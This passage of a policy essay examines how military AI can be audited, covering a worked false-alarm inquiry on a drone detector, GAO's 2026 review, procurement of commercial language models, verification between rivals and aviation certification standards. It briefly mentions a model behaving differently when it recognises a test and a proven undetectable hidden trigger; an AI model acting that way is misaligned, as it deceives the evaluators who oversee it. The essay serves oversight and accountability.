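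The scheme fits the missile-battery detector less well. An air force that owns the weights and training data can let an auditor inspect them without the apparatus needed to audit a company with many models. But even an audit at the highest level would not explain why the detector made a particular mistake in a particular field.

### Tracing a false alarm

Suppose the detector marks a vehicle as a launcher. The operator forwards the image to the targeting staff, but a second drone then sees farm workers unloading drainage pipes from it. Nobody attacks the lorry, and the air force wants to know what went wrong. The log contains this entry:

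| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and flight | 14:07:32, flight 212 |
| Image | The frame as the model received it, with its hash |
| Software | Model 3.2, with its hash; threshold 0.90 |
| Output | Launcher, score 0.94 |
| Operator | Viewed for 11 seconds, then forwarded |

With a full set of records, the inquiry could go like this:

1. From the log to the model. Investigators run the saved frame through version 3.2 and again get 0.94, so the display and the radio link weren't to blame. Version 3.1 gives the same frame 0.41. The fault therefore probably came with the last retraining, which the developers carried out to help the detector find launchers under tarpaulins.
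2. From the model to the data. The version record shows that the main addition was batch 17, a set of 600 images of covered vehicles. The investigators retrain the model five times with the batch and five times without it, since a single pair of copies could differ by chance. With the batch, the lorry scores between 0.89 and 0.96. Without it, the scores are between 0.38 and 0.55.
3. From the data to the labelling rule. Two people labelled each image in batch 17. In 140 cases, one wrote "launcher" and the other "unsure, could be pipes or timber". The labelling guide told the contractor to record all such cases as launchers, because a missed battery was worse than a false alarm. When the investigators retrain without those 140 images, the lorry's score falls below the threshold every time.

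The rule had turned doubtful examples into certain ones, and the model learned that a long load under a tarpaulin was a launcher. The air force can now change the rule, relabel the images and test the new version on ordinary lorries. It can also search the logs for other covered vehicles that version 3.2 marked, some of which may still be on a target list. (The choice to favour false alarms over misses is a value decision, and somebody should have recorded who made it.)

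Now suppose the contractor delivered only the final labels. The investigators can still trace the error to batch 17, but they find 600 images all labelled "launcher", with no sign that anyone had doubts. The labellers may have been careless, the rule may have been bad, or the labels may have been correct and the model needed more pictures of lorries for comparison. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the investigators can't pick out the 140 images they need to test whether the rule was bad. They also can't check what the vehicles were, because the vehicles left long ago.

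New labellers could mark the images they find doubtful, which might be enough to repair the model. But the new marks would not show what the contractor's staff thought at the time or what instructions they had, so the inquiry into responsibility would get no further than batch 17.

Other gaps in the records would stop the investigation sooner. Without the frame, investigators would have no input to run through the model. If the log left out the model version, they might spend weeks examining the wrong one.

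### What the records cost

Video takes up most of the storage. At 10 megabits a second, an hour of video needs 4.5 gigabytes, so 20 drones that each fly five hours a day would produce about 160 terabytes a year. A headquarters could store that, but a unit at the front may struggle to send it there. Keeping only the frames that raised an alarm would take far less space. At 5 megabytes a frame, the 1,098 alarms from the earlier search of 100,000 objects would need about 5.5 gigabytes.

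Keeping only alarms discards the records of missed batteries. Adding a random sample of the other objects hardly helps when targets are rare. In that search, there was one missed target among 98,902 objects without an alarm, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it. Keeping objects that scored just below the threshold, along with all video of places where another source later finds a battery, would probably work better.

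Some drones don't return, and their logs may be lost with them. A one-way attack drone destroys its log on impact, and the enemy may shoot down a reconnaissance drone or jam its link. Operators can preserve part of the record by saving the model's hash and settings on the ground before launch, which takes almost no effort. In flight, the drone could also send a small image and score for each detection. But any transmission can help an enemy locate the drone, so a crew may reasonably decide not to transmit and accept a less complete record.

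Some data can't be recovered or recreated. A battlefield looks different an hour later, and a commercial supplier may withdraw an old language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that organisations may need to delete older material from their databases. The hash of a deleted image can confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the original, but nobody can rebuild the image from the hash.

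Good records would also help an enemy. A table of the conditions in which the detector does badly would show how to hide from it, and someone with the weights could test camouflage on a computer until the detector's score dropped. The need for secrecy justifies limiting who reads the records, but not failing to keep them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or giving different auditors different parts of the material. They also mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested protected computing environments in which neither side can see the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that were not in service.

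The least visible burden is time spent on paperwork that nobody checks. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional, since the field moves fast and they work on several projects at once. In an October GAO report covered by NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials acknowledged that military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. More forms are unlikely to fix that, because a developer who expects no one to read a provenance form has good reason to copy last year's.

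An auditor could spot-check the records with little effort by picking 30 training images at random and asking for the full history of each. If a tenth of all the histories are incomplete, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could also invent a false alarm and time how long the staff take to trace it to a label.

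## Who can audit military AI, and do they?

An auditor who asks for the history of 30 training images must have clearance to open the files, enough skill to understand them, and no stake in the findings. Few people in defence meet all three requirements. The people who know a system best usually have a stake in it because they built or bought it, and people without a stake often lack permission to see it.

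| Auditor | Independence | Clearance | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme staff | Low | Yes | High on their own system | Everything the supplier hands over |
| Separate test office | Moderate, since it has the same minister | Yes | High in testing, often thin in machine learning | The system, and the data if the contract allows |
| Legislature's audit body | High | Some staff | High in management, variable in models | A legal right to government records |
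| Cleared outside firm | Depends on who pays | Some staff | Potentially the highest | Whatever the client grants |
| Ally | High, but with a friendship to protect | For shared material | Varies | Whatever the owner releases |
| International inspectors | Highest | None | Nobody has built it yet | None |

The programme's staff would trace the missile-battery detector's false alarm to batch 17 fastest because they know where the contractor's files are. But they also hired the contractor, promised a delivery date, and may have approved the labelling rule. Other auditors will rely on the staff's checks, but readers of the staff's report can't tell whether "no problems found" reflects careful checking or hope.

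Armed forces give some of the testing to a separate office. The Pentagon's is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, but the secretary decides how many people work there.

GAO is further from the programme. It works for Congress, has a legal right to agencies' records, and employs staff with security clearances. It mostly examines management, such as whether an office has a plan and the people to carry it out. It would be well suited to finding out who approved the labelling rule for batch 17. It would need machine-learning specialists and time with the model to discover that the detector relies on access roads.

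Outside firms may have those specialists, but hiring one doesn't guarantee a real check. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and that QinetiQ had failed in its role. Everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had a long record of safe flying, which is much the same mistake as trusting a detector because it scored 95%.

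Allies have a practical reason to audit the detector, because they may buy it or attack targets it found. No international body has a mandate to inspect military AI.

### Internal and external transparency

Marijan observes that armed forces have promised a good deal of transparency to their own operators and commanders but very little to outsiders.

The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, is a good example. It asks for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit. A state could comply fully without showing anything to its own parliament. Each state also sets its own procedures, so the same word "auditable" can cover very different practices. (Canada and Portugal lead a working group that is meant to develop common ones.)

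Internal transparency also tends to be limited to what operators need. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wanted to follow the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" did. That is reasonable for someone using the system, but Marijan argues that investigators later need more, because they have to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made a bad decision.

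Marijan expects militaries to audit their systems internally and thinks outside evaluation is unlikely in the near term. States see AI as central to future power, and details of how a system works could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with it. This argument is convincing when applied to foreign inspectors, but less so for bodies like GAO, which are part of the state but independent of the military. They can read classified files and publish a summary, though the value of their audits depends on how much they examine.

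### GAO's 2026 review

GAO published its review of responsible AI in the department on 14 October 2026, after a Senate committee asked for it. Its investigators surveyed ten of the department's components, each of which reported on one selected use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and three defence agencies. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

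The yardstick was a set of six "Responsible AI tenets" from a 2021 memorandum, which grew out of the department's ethical principles and cover matters such as governance, verification and monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the answers:

| Subject | Answers for the ten uses |
|---|---|
| Do the system's requirements match the tenets? | In four cases, none did |
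| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had one or had begun |
| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

The four cases with no matching requirements are the most worrying, because testers and auditors check a system against its requirements. If the requirements don't include logging the detector's alarms, a supplier who delivers it without a log has done nothing wrong. The four offices broke no rule either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

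A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so the six offices that reported risks may have done better work than the four that reported none. The three "don't know" answers about monitoring are harder to excuse. A detector can start missing targets without giving any sign of it, as in the case of the camouflaged batteries, and a force would find this out through monitoring.

These figures can't be extended to the whole department. GAO warned that the ten cases don't represent the others. They are under 3% of the 378 uses the department had reported, and officials told GAO that the true number of uses was probably higher. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, four failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The findings about individual systems are also based on officials' answers to a survey.

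The survey ran from June to August 2025, ending about five months before the January 2026 strategy. GAO's figures therefore describe oversight before the push for speed and can't measure the effect of that push.

GAO's findings about the department's central oversight are firmer, because they don't depend on a sample. In 2023 the department authorised ten Responsible AI posts in its AI office, the CDAO, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. That is one person for every 126 reported uses, although the components do most of the work themselves. The council that coordinates Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that working together would have helped with. Of the 64 lines of work in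 the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

Skilled staff are in short supply more generally. GAO had earlier asked the department to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Until the department identifies its AI specialists, it will have trouble choosing auditors from among them.

Bot Mutiny reports that two military services described problems with access in a survey by Congress's auditors. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where the most sensitive military uses would probably be. The Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

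GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Both changes would help, but neither would require anyone to open a model or dataset to inspection.

Outsiders have little information about military AI. The Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies have to submit, as GAO noted in an earlier review of generative AI, so journalists and academics don't even have a list to start from.

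### The push for speed

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that the department's committees took months or years to make decisions. He expected a long race in military AI and thought moving too slowly would harm national security more than "imperfect alignment".

His strategy that month turned this into targets. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a main criterion for future purchases is whether the department can deploy a supplier's newest models within 30 days of their public release. The AI office reports monthly on how fast projects deploy. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including those for testing and certification. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying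 that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks".

Limiting waivers to non-statutory rules protects less than it seems to. The test manual that calls for an independent test set is department policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive it. Independence is also a problem. In August 2025 the department moved its AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The team that removes barriers works in the same under secretary's office, so an official who objected to a waiver would be objecting to a colleague with the same boss.

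Hegseth had already cut the operational test office to about half its size in May 2025. His memorandum left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office still has its legal duties, so the smaller staff must evaluate every major weapon, and more of those weapons now contain models that change.

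In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. It calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but its section on assurance also requires agencies to test AI systems rigorously and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and holds commanders accountable for lawful use.

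The White House justifies this policy by blaming earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single suppliers, and by pointing out that rivals are fielding AI of their own. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians. These are serious reasons, and even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the policy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. They object that the department didn't build up its ability to evaluate models at the same time. They also report that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, so cutting the rules hasn't reliably made the department faster either.

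Kane and Chaudhry also say that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to assurance. They are right about the funding and overall responsibility, but the memorandum does assign the test methods to named officials. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, are more favourable. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees testing moving from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

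A buyer who waits for a model's public release and then has 30 days to audit it could at best manage a quick version of the weakest audit, because even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels takes weeks to a few months. With eight suppliers each releasing four new models a year, evaluators would also have to start a new audit about every 11 days.

Testing models before release would make the 30-day target much less alarming. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a June order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models and gives the NSA a central role. The agency has clearance and plenty of skill, but the scheme is voluntary. The White House doesn't plan to publish the criteria it will use for advanced models, according to an opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The White House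 gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*. If so, Congress and the public would learn that a model had passed but not which criteria it had met.

### Britain

The British system also relies heavily on internal checks. Under the Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, JSP 936 (2024), each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. An ethics panel that includes outside academics and industry experts advises the ministry but can't block a project. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the ministry to let the panel review how the ministry's ethical principles work in practice, and to publish the panel's membership, agendas and minutes.

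The National Audit Office, the British Parliament's equivalent of GAO, has a legal right to the Ministry of Defence's documents. However, there seems to be no public survey of individual British military AI systems comparable to GAO's. Britain also has no equivalent of the American test director, who is legally required to report to Congress.

The Ministry of Defence has a useful precedent from the Nimrod disaster. After Haddon-Cave's review, the ministry set up a separate aviation authority, now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which sits outside the commands that fly the aircraft. It can stop unsafe activity and investigates accidents. Something similar could work for AI, but the present authority deals with safety, so a detector that wrongly reports farm lorries to the targeting staff as possible targets would probably fall outside its work as long as the drone flew normally.

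### Models that belong to somebody else

An air force can insist on owning the weights and data of a detector it commissions, but a headquarters usually can't do the same with a commercial language model. Militaries now use such models in core parts of their work.

Anthropic's Claude is the clearest case. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven software to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude supplied document summaries to the program staff used to plan strikes. Which account is right matters a lot for responsibility, and the logs should show it, but no outsider can read them.

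Suppose investigators with every clearance wanted to know why the system ranked one building near the top of a list. Central Command would normally have the list, the output and the record of what staff did next. Palantir would know how its software built the request to the model, including which documents it retrieved. Only Anthropic would have the training data and the model's history, but its engineers couldn't read the classified request without clearance. The investigators would need all three organisations to cooperate, and each might have a reason to blame the other two.

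The relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic has since broken down. Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Anthropic has challenged the supply-chain designation in court, and in October 2026 it asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case.

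Having more suppliers should make the department less dependent on any one of them, and a buyer with eight to choose from can favour one that opens its model to inspection. But each new supplier brings its own secrets and another model to evaluate. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

The dispute with Anthropic was about control rather than audit, because Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses. An auditor only needs to inspect a system and has no power to switch it off. The Pentagon could therefore reject every supplier's restrictions and still demand full access for its own examiners and for GAO's.

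### What a contract could say

Access to a commercial model depends mostly on the contract, since a supplier has no general duty to open its files. American contracts normally let GAO examine a company's records that bear directly on the work. A supplier could argue that this covers invoices and not the training data of a model it sells to everyone. For the language model in a planning assistant, a careful buyer would want at least these terms:

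- Changes. The supplier announces each change in advance and keeps the old version for an agreed number of years, so that investigators can rerun it.
- Testing. Government testers can query the exact version in service, on government computers, so that the supplier never sees the questions and can't tune the model to them.
- Internals. Cleared evaluators can examine the weights, if necessary on the supplier's premises. Many suppliers will resist this one, because a stolen copy of the weights could cost them their business.
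- Data. The supplier describes where the training data came from and lets evaluators search them, for example for published tests.
- Passing it on. Subcontractors accept the same terms, and the buyer may show the results to GAO and the inspector general. With Claude in Maven, a contract that bound only Palantir would have missed the company with the weights.

The June memorandum covers part of the first. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system that forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to prevent a supplier from cutting off the military in wartime. Enforcing the ban on unapproved changes requires a way to tell whether a model has changed, such as comparing hashes, which an auditor also needs.

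The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Those policies include rigorous testing, so an agency could argue that a supplier who keeps refusing to open its model to testers should lose the contract. The White House probably wrote this provision with Anthropic's usage limits in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover refusals of testing too.

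Without such terms, buyers rely on suppliers' self-certification, which Marijan warns developers can game. A programme office that does negotiate good access may be the only one that knows how it did so. GAO has reported that officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI, such as useful terms on data rights or testing, because no policy required them to collect any.

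### The audits promised for December

Six companies that develop AI or make chips for it have agreed to some outside scrutiny. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. On 3 December they accepted deadlines for carrying it out. Each will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

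It is unclear from the published wording whether these audits cover the versions on classified networks. The companies hire the auditors, and the announced commitments don't mention security clearance, so an auditor might never learn what a military version looks like. Brundage and colleagues warned about this gap between public and customised versions. Stan (2026) also points out, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the auditors have no set deadline.

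The audits could still be useful to a military buyer. If an auditor found that a base model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the finding would probably matter for versions built on that model too. But the auditor wouldn't see the military's instructions to the model, the documents the model searches, or the software around it. Palantir, which gave the targeting staff access to Claude, isn't among the six.

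The simplest remedy would be for the government to require, as a condition of sale, that an audit team member with a security clearance compare the military version with the public one and report the differences to the buyer. The companies already have to choose their auditors by 31 December, so they could choose some with clearance.

### Inspection between rivals

Everything so far assumes an auditor on the same side. Rival states would have to verify each other's AI without trusting each other, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear missiles. Under New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, since the inspectors needed only the number.

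Inspectors can count missiles, but AI has no equivalent number. A missile is large, takes months to build and shows up on satellite images at several stages, whereas anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them in seconds. A drone that waits for a human to approve each attack may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference is a software setting. The owner could change that setting the day after an inspection, while a count of missiles stays roughly right until the next visit.

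Limits on military AI would also apply mostly to its behaviour. To verify a promise that a person approves every strike, inspectors would need logs from real operations, which include targets, sources and methods. An enemy that examined the detector closely would learn how to hide from it. Covers solved the equivalent problem for warheads, but nobody can cover the sensitive part of a neural network and still see what the network does.

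Monitoring computing power is one proposal for getting around this, and some arithmetic shows where it would work. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A large language model might take 10²⁶ operations to train:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years on one chip

To train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about three months, a state would need some 30,000 chips and tens of megawatts of electricity, which are hard to hide. Training a missile-battery detector might take 10²⁰ operations, a million times fewer. A single chip could do that in about three days, and no inspector would find it. Adapting an existing language model for targeting also takes much less computing than training it, so a state could honestly declare a civilian model and then turn it into a military one.

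Inspectors could learn more about a large training run than how much electricity it used. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights being trained. The chips' owner would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun parts of it to check that the results match the saved fingerprints. This could verify, for example, that a run stayed below an agreed size. The method requires a full account of where the chips are and hardware that both sides trust, and the United States and China have neither today.

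Inspectors can use cryptography to check a model without seeing it. Suppose a state has a model that detects missile launchers. The state first gives inspectors a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model. The inspectors then supply 1,000 images of ambulances and buses. The state runs the model on them and returns its answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gave those answers but reveals nothing else about its weights. If the model marked none of the 1,000 vehicles as launchers, the rule of three puts its error rate on such images below about 0.3%.

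The proof would be sound, but it can't show that the drones carry the committed model in wartime. It also wouldn't rule out a hidden trigger, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model can contain one that no feasible number of queries would find. Making such proofs also takes far more computing than running the model, which is a minor problem for a small detector but a serious obstacle for a large language model.

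Marijan suggests that states start with the less ambitious step of exchanging information about policies, test procedures and the degree of human control in different systems. They could also rule out some uses, such as AI in nuclear weapons, where the risk is greatest. These steps are not verification, and governments worry about how much detail to share even on testing. But if a state has told others when it retests a retrained model, they can at least ask about those tests after an accident.

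## What can standards contribute?

Two states may both promise to retest every retrained model but mean very different things. One might rerun the full set of test images on the drone's own computer, while the other might try a dozen images on a laptop. A standard is a published agreement on such matters. It can give auditors shared terms, a list of the evidence developers must keep, and criteria for passing or failing.

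Criteria are the hardest part to agree on, and many AI standards and policies leave them out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it. But it gives no scale of dependability and leaves the officials who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. An auditor could use the policy to show that nobody had judged the evidence for the missile-battery detector, but not to show that a 95% detection rate was too low.

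### What a certificate means

Suppliers can advertise very different certificates as evidence that their AI is trustworthy, so a buyer needs to know whether the standard behind each one covers an organisation, a development process or a finished product.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations. It requires a company to run a management system for AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can be certified without the certifier measuring how well its models perform. ED-324/ARP6983, which aviation engineers are still drafting, covers the process of developing a particular machine-learning component. ED-14, known in the United States as DO-160, covers products. It sets out environmental conditions and test procedures for airborne equipment, so a laboratory can heat, freeze or shake a device and report whether it still works.

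| What the standard covers | Example | What passing means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working system for managing AI | Whether any particular model is good |
| A development process | ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | The team took the required steps for this model and kept the evidence | Whether the model suits the buyer's mission |
| A product | ED-14/DO-160 | The equipment passed the stated tests | How it behaves in other conditions |

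No public product standard seems to exist for recognising missile batteries. Such a standard would need an agreed set of test images, and suppliers would tune their models to those images if they could see them.

### From the V to the W

Engineers usually picture the development of aircraft systems as a V. A team works down the left side, breaking what the system has to do into smaller and smaller requirements, until programmers write the code at the bottom. Testers then work up the right side, checking the pieces, then combinations of pieces, and finally the whole system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

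*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes an informal version of the testing that certification requires, for a system connecting a language model to drone autopilots. The team wrote its main requirements first, then ran 937 tests on individual tools and safety checks and 116 on the software working with simulated autopilots. A certification programme would also have required the team to trace each test to a requirement and to have the more critical software checked independently.

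This approach fails for machine learning, as three aircraft industry engineers explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). A reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but can't do that with a weight. Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised, also becomes useless as a measure of test quality. In ordinary software, low coverage is important because it reveals untested parts. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single image can produce 100% coverage.

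The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed a W-shaped cycle, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as the V-model with added steps for training the model and verifying the learning process. The first V takes place on the development computer, and the second on the hardware that will run the model in service. For the missile-battery detector, the steps in the TAID Working Group's version would go like this:

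1. **Requirements.** The team defines what the "AI constituent" has to do and the operational design domain it has to work in, including the types of launcher, altitudes, seasons and cameras. The constituent is the model plus the processing before and after it. The team has to test them together because a different crop or threshold changes the result.
2. **Data management.** The team plans its sources, collects and prepares the images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. An auditor can compare the images with the domain defined in the first step.
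3. **Model design.** Developers choose an architecture and a learning algorithm, then train and compare candidate models. They may shrink the best one by removing some weights or storing them with fewer digits.
4. **Checks on the development computer.** Testers use data kept aside for them. They also check properties such as stability, meaning that small changes to the training data don't produce a very different model.
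5. **Design for the target hardware.** Engineers decide which chips and software on the drone will run the constituent, and how it will connect to everything else on board.
6. **Building.** Programmers and hardware engineers can follow the existing aviation standards here, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware.
7. **Checks on the target hardware.** Testers check the separate items on the drone's computer, then put the constituent together and test it there.

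The last step can find faults that the fourth can't. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.90. The model scores a launcher at 0.91 on the development computer, but the shrunken version on the drone scores it at 0.89 and raises no alarm. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checks on separate pieces of software or hardware can't establish whether the installed model still matches the trained one. The testers could run the same 10,000 frames through both versions and examine every frame on which the results differ.

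The main benefit for an auditor is that each step leaves evidence for the next. Under EASA's guidance, developers should document the whole path from raw data to the delivered model. In the inquiry into the lorry carrying drainage pipes, that record should lead investigators to batch 17. Whether they could also find the labellers' doubts would depend on how the team chose to check its labels.

The drone team notes that the W-shaped cycle assumes the developer controls the training. A team that uses another company's language model lacks that control. A headquarters that buys such a model can define its requirements and test the installed system, but the supplier has already completed the second and third steps, perhaps without keeping the evidence.

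### Seven years of drafting

The W-shaped cycle is also the core of ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing the standard together, so it has two numbers. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and was on draft 5B in December 2023, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

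The committee missed that target. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in early December 2026, with a new target of 31 December. The title has also changed from "guidelines" to "considerations", which sounds less demanding, though the title alone is weak evidence of the contents.

The first edition will cover only supervised learning models that stop learning before they enter service. It will exclude information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports. An air force worried about poisoned data, or about operators who approve every alarm, would need other guidance.

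Aviation authorities grade functions by criticality, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first edition is also limited to grades C and below, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

These grades fit targeting badly because they mainly reflect the danger to an aircraft and the people aboard. The detector could get a low grade even though its errors might kill people on the ground. TAID Working Group members want military standards to consider risks to the mission as well as safety. That would help, but the assessment also needs to consider harm to civilians separately.

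EASA, a civil regulator, published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 without waiting for the committee, and was still preparing its responses to comments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. ED-324 should become an accepted way to comply with the rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). In June 2026, EASA also extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present. Military authorities approve their own aircraft, so they could adopt any of this but don't have to.

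A regulator can also approve a system without a finished standard. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company submitted a paper to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the network's design and intended conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would be needed. The participants had deliberately chosen an easy case, graded D, in which the pilot can ignore the advice. An air force could make a similar agreement for its detector now, though negotiating one for every new system would take a lot of time.

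### Britain and the European Defence Agency

JSP 936 applies to a wide range of British military AI, including image recognition for reconnaissance, decision support and language models used in personnel work. It excludes everyday tools such as search engines, and office assistants whose output carries little risk. Programmes should adopt civil standards where possible and consult military ones for what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the "military delta", the extra demands of military use. For example, a team that buys a civil drone has to work out how military conditions differ from the ones it was designed for, then test how far its performance drops.

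JSP 936 also allows "tailoring", which means a team that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if the team assesses and manages the added risk. This is sensible, since some requirements won't suit every kind of AI. But two systems can comply with the policy after meeting quite different requirements, so an auditor should ask for the list of departures early.

In 2025 the European Defence Agency published the TAID Working Group's list of 56 relevant standards alongside its white paper. Of these, 27 had been published, 28 were unfinished, and one series had no date. They cover subjects such as data quality, bias, explainability and testing, and one, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, deals with building values into a design. None of the 56 is specific to defence, though one is for railway signalling.

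The white paper says that standards cover terminology and general guidance fairly well, though they still need refining for military use. It finds that two gaps matter a lot in defence, namely how to learn from scarce data ("data frugality") and how to approve a model that changes often. Most standards work also covers only supervised learning, which leaves out many of the systems that armed forces now want.

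### NATO's missing standard

On 7 February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a "user-friendly" certification standard, due by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles for responsible AI into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

There is no public sign that NATO finished it. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion. A NATO adviser's slides from May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), list standards among the board's tasks and warn that technology is outpacing them. NATO's revised AI strategy, adopted two months later, still treats "a growing range of standards" as something to achieve. In 2025, NATO leaders endorsed a plan promising "NATO standards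 of approval" for new technologies.

NATO's work on a standard may have turned into a checklist instead. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, told Breaking Defense that his team and NATO had together adapted the Pentagon's checklist to NATO's principles, and that the NATO version isn't public (*Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*). NATO could also have finished a standard and kept it private. In either case, a supplier can't get a public certificate against the document, and an outside auditor can't use it.

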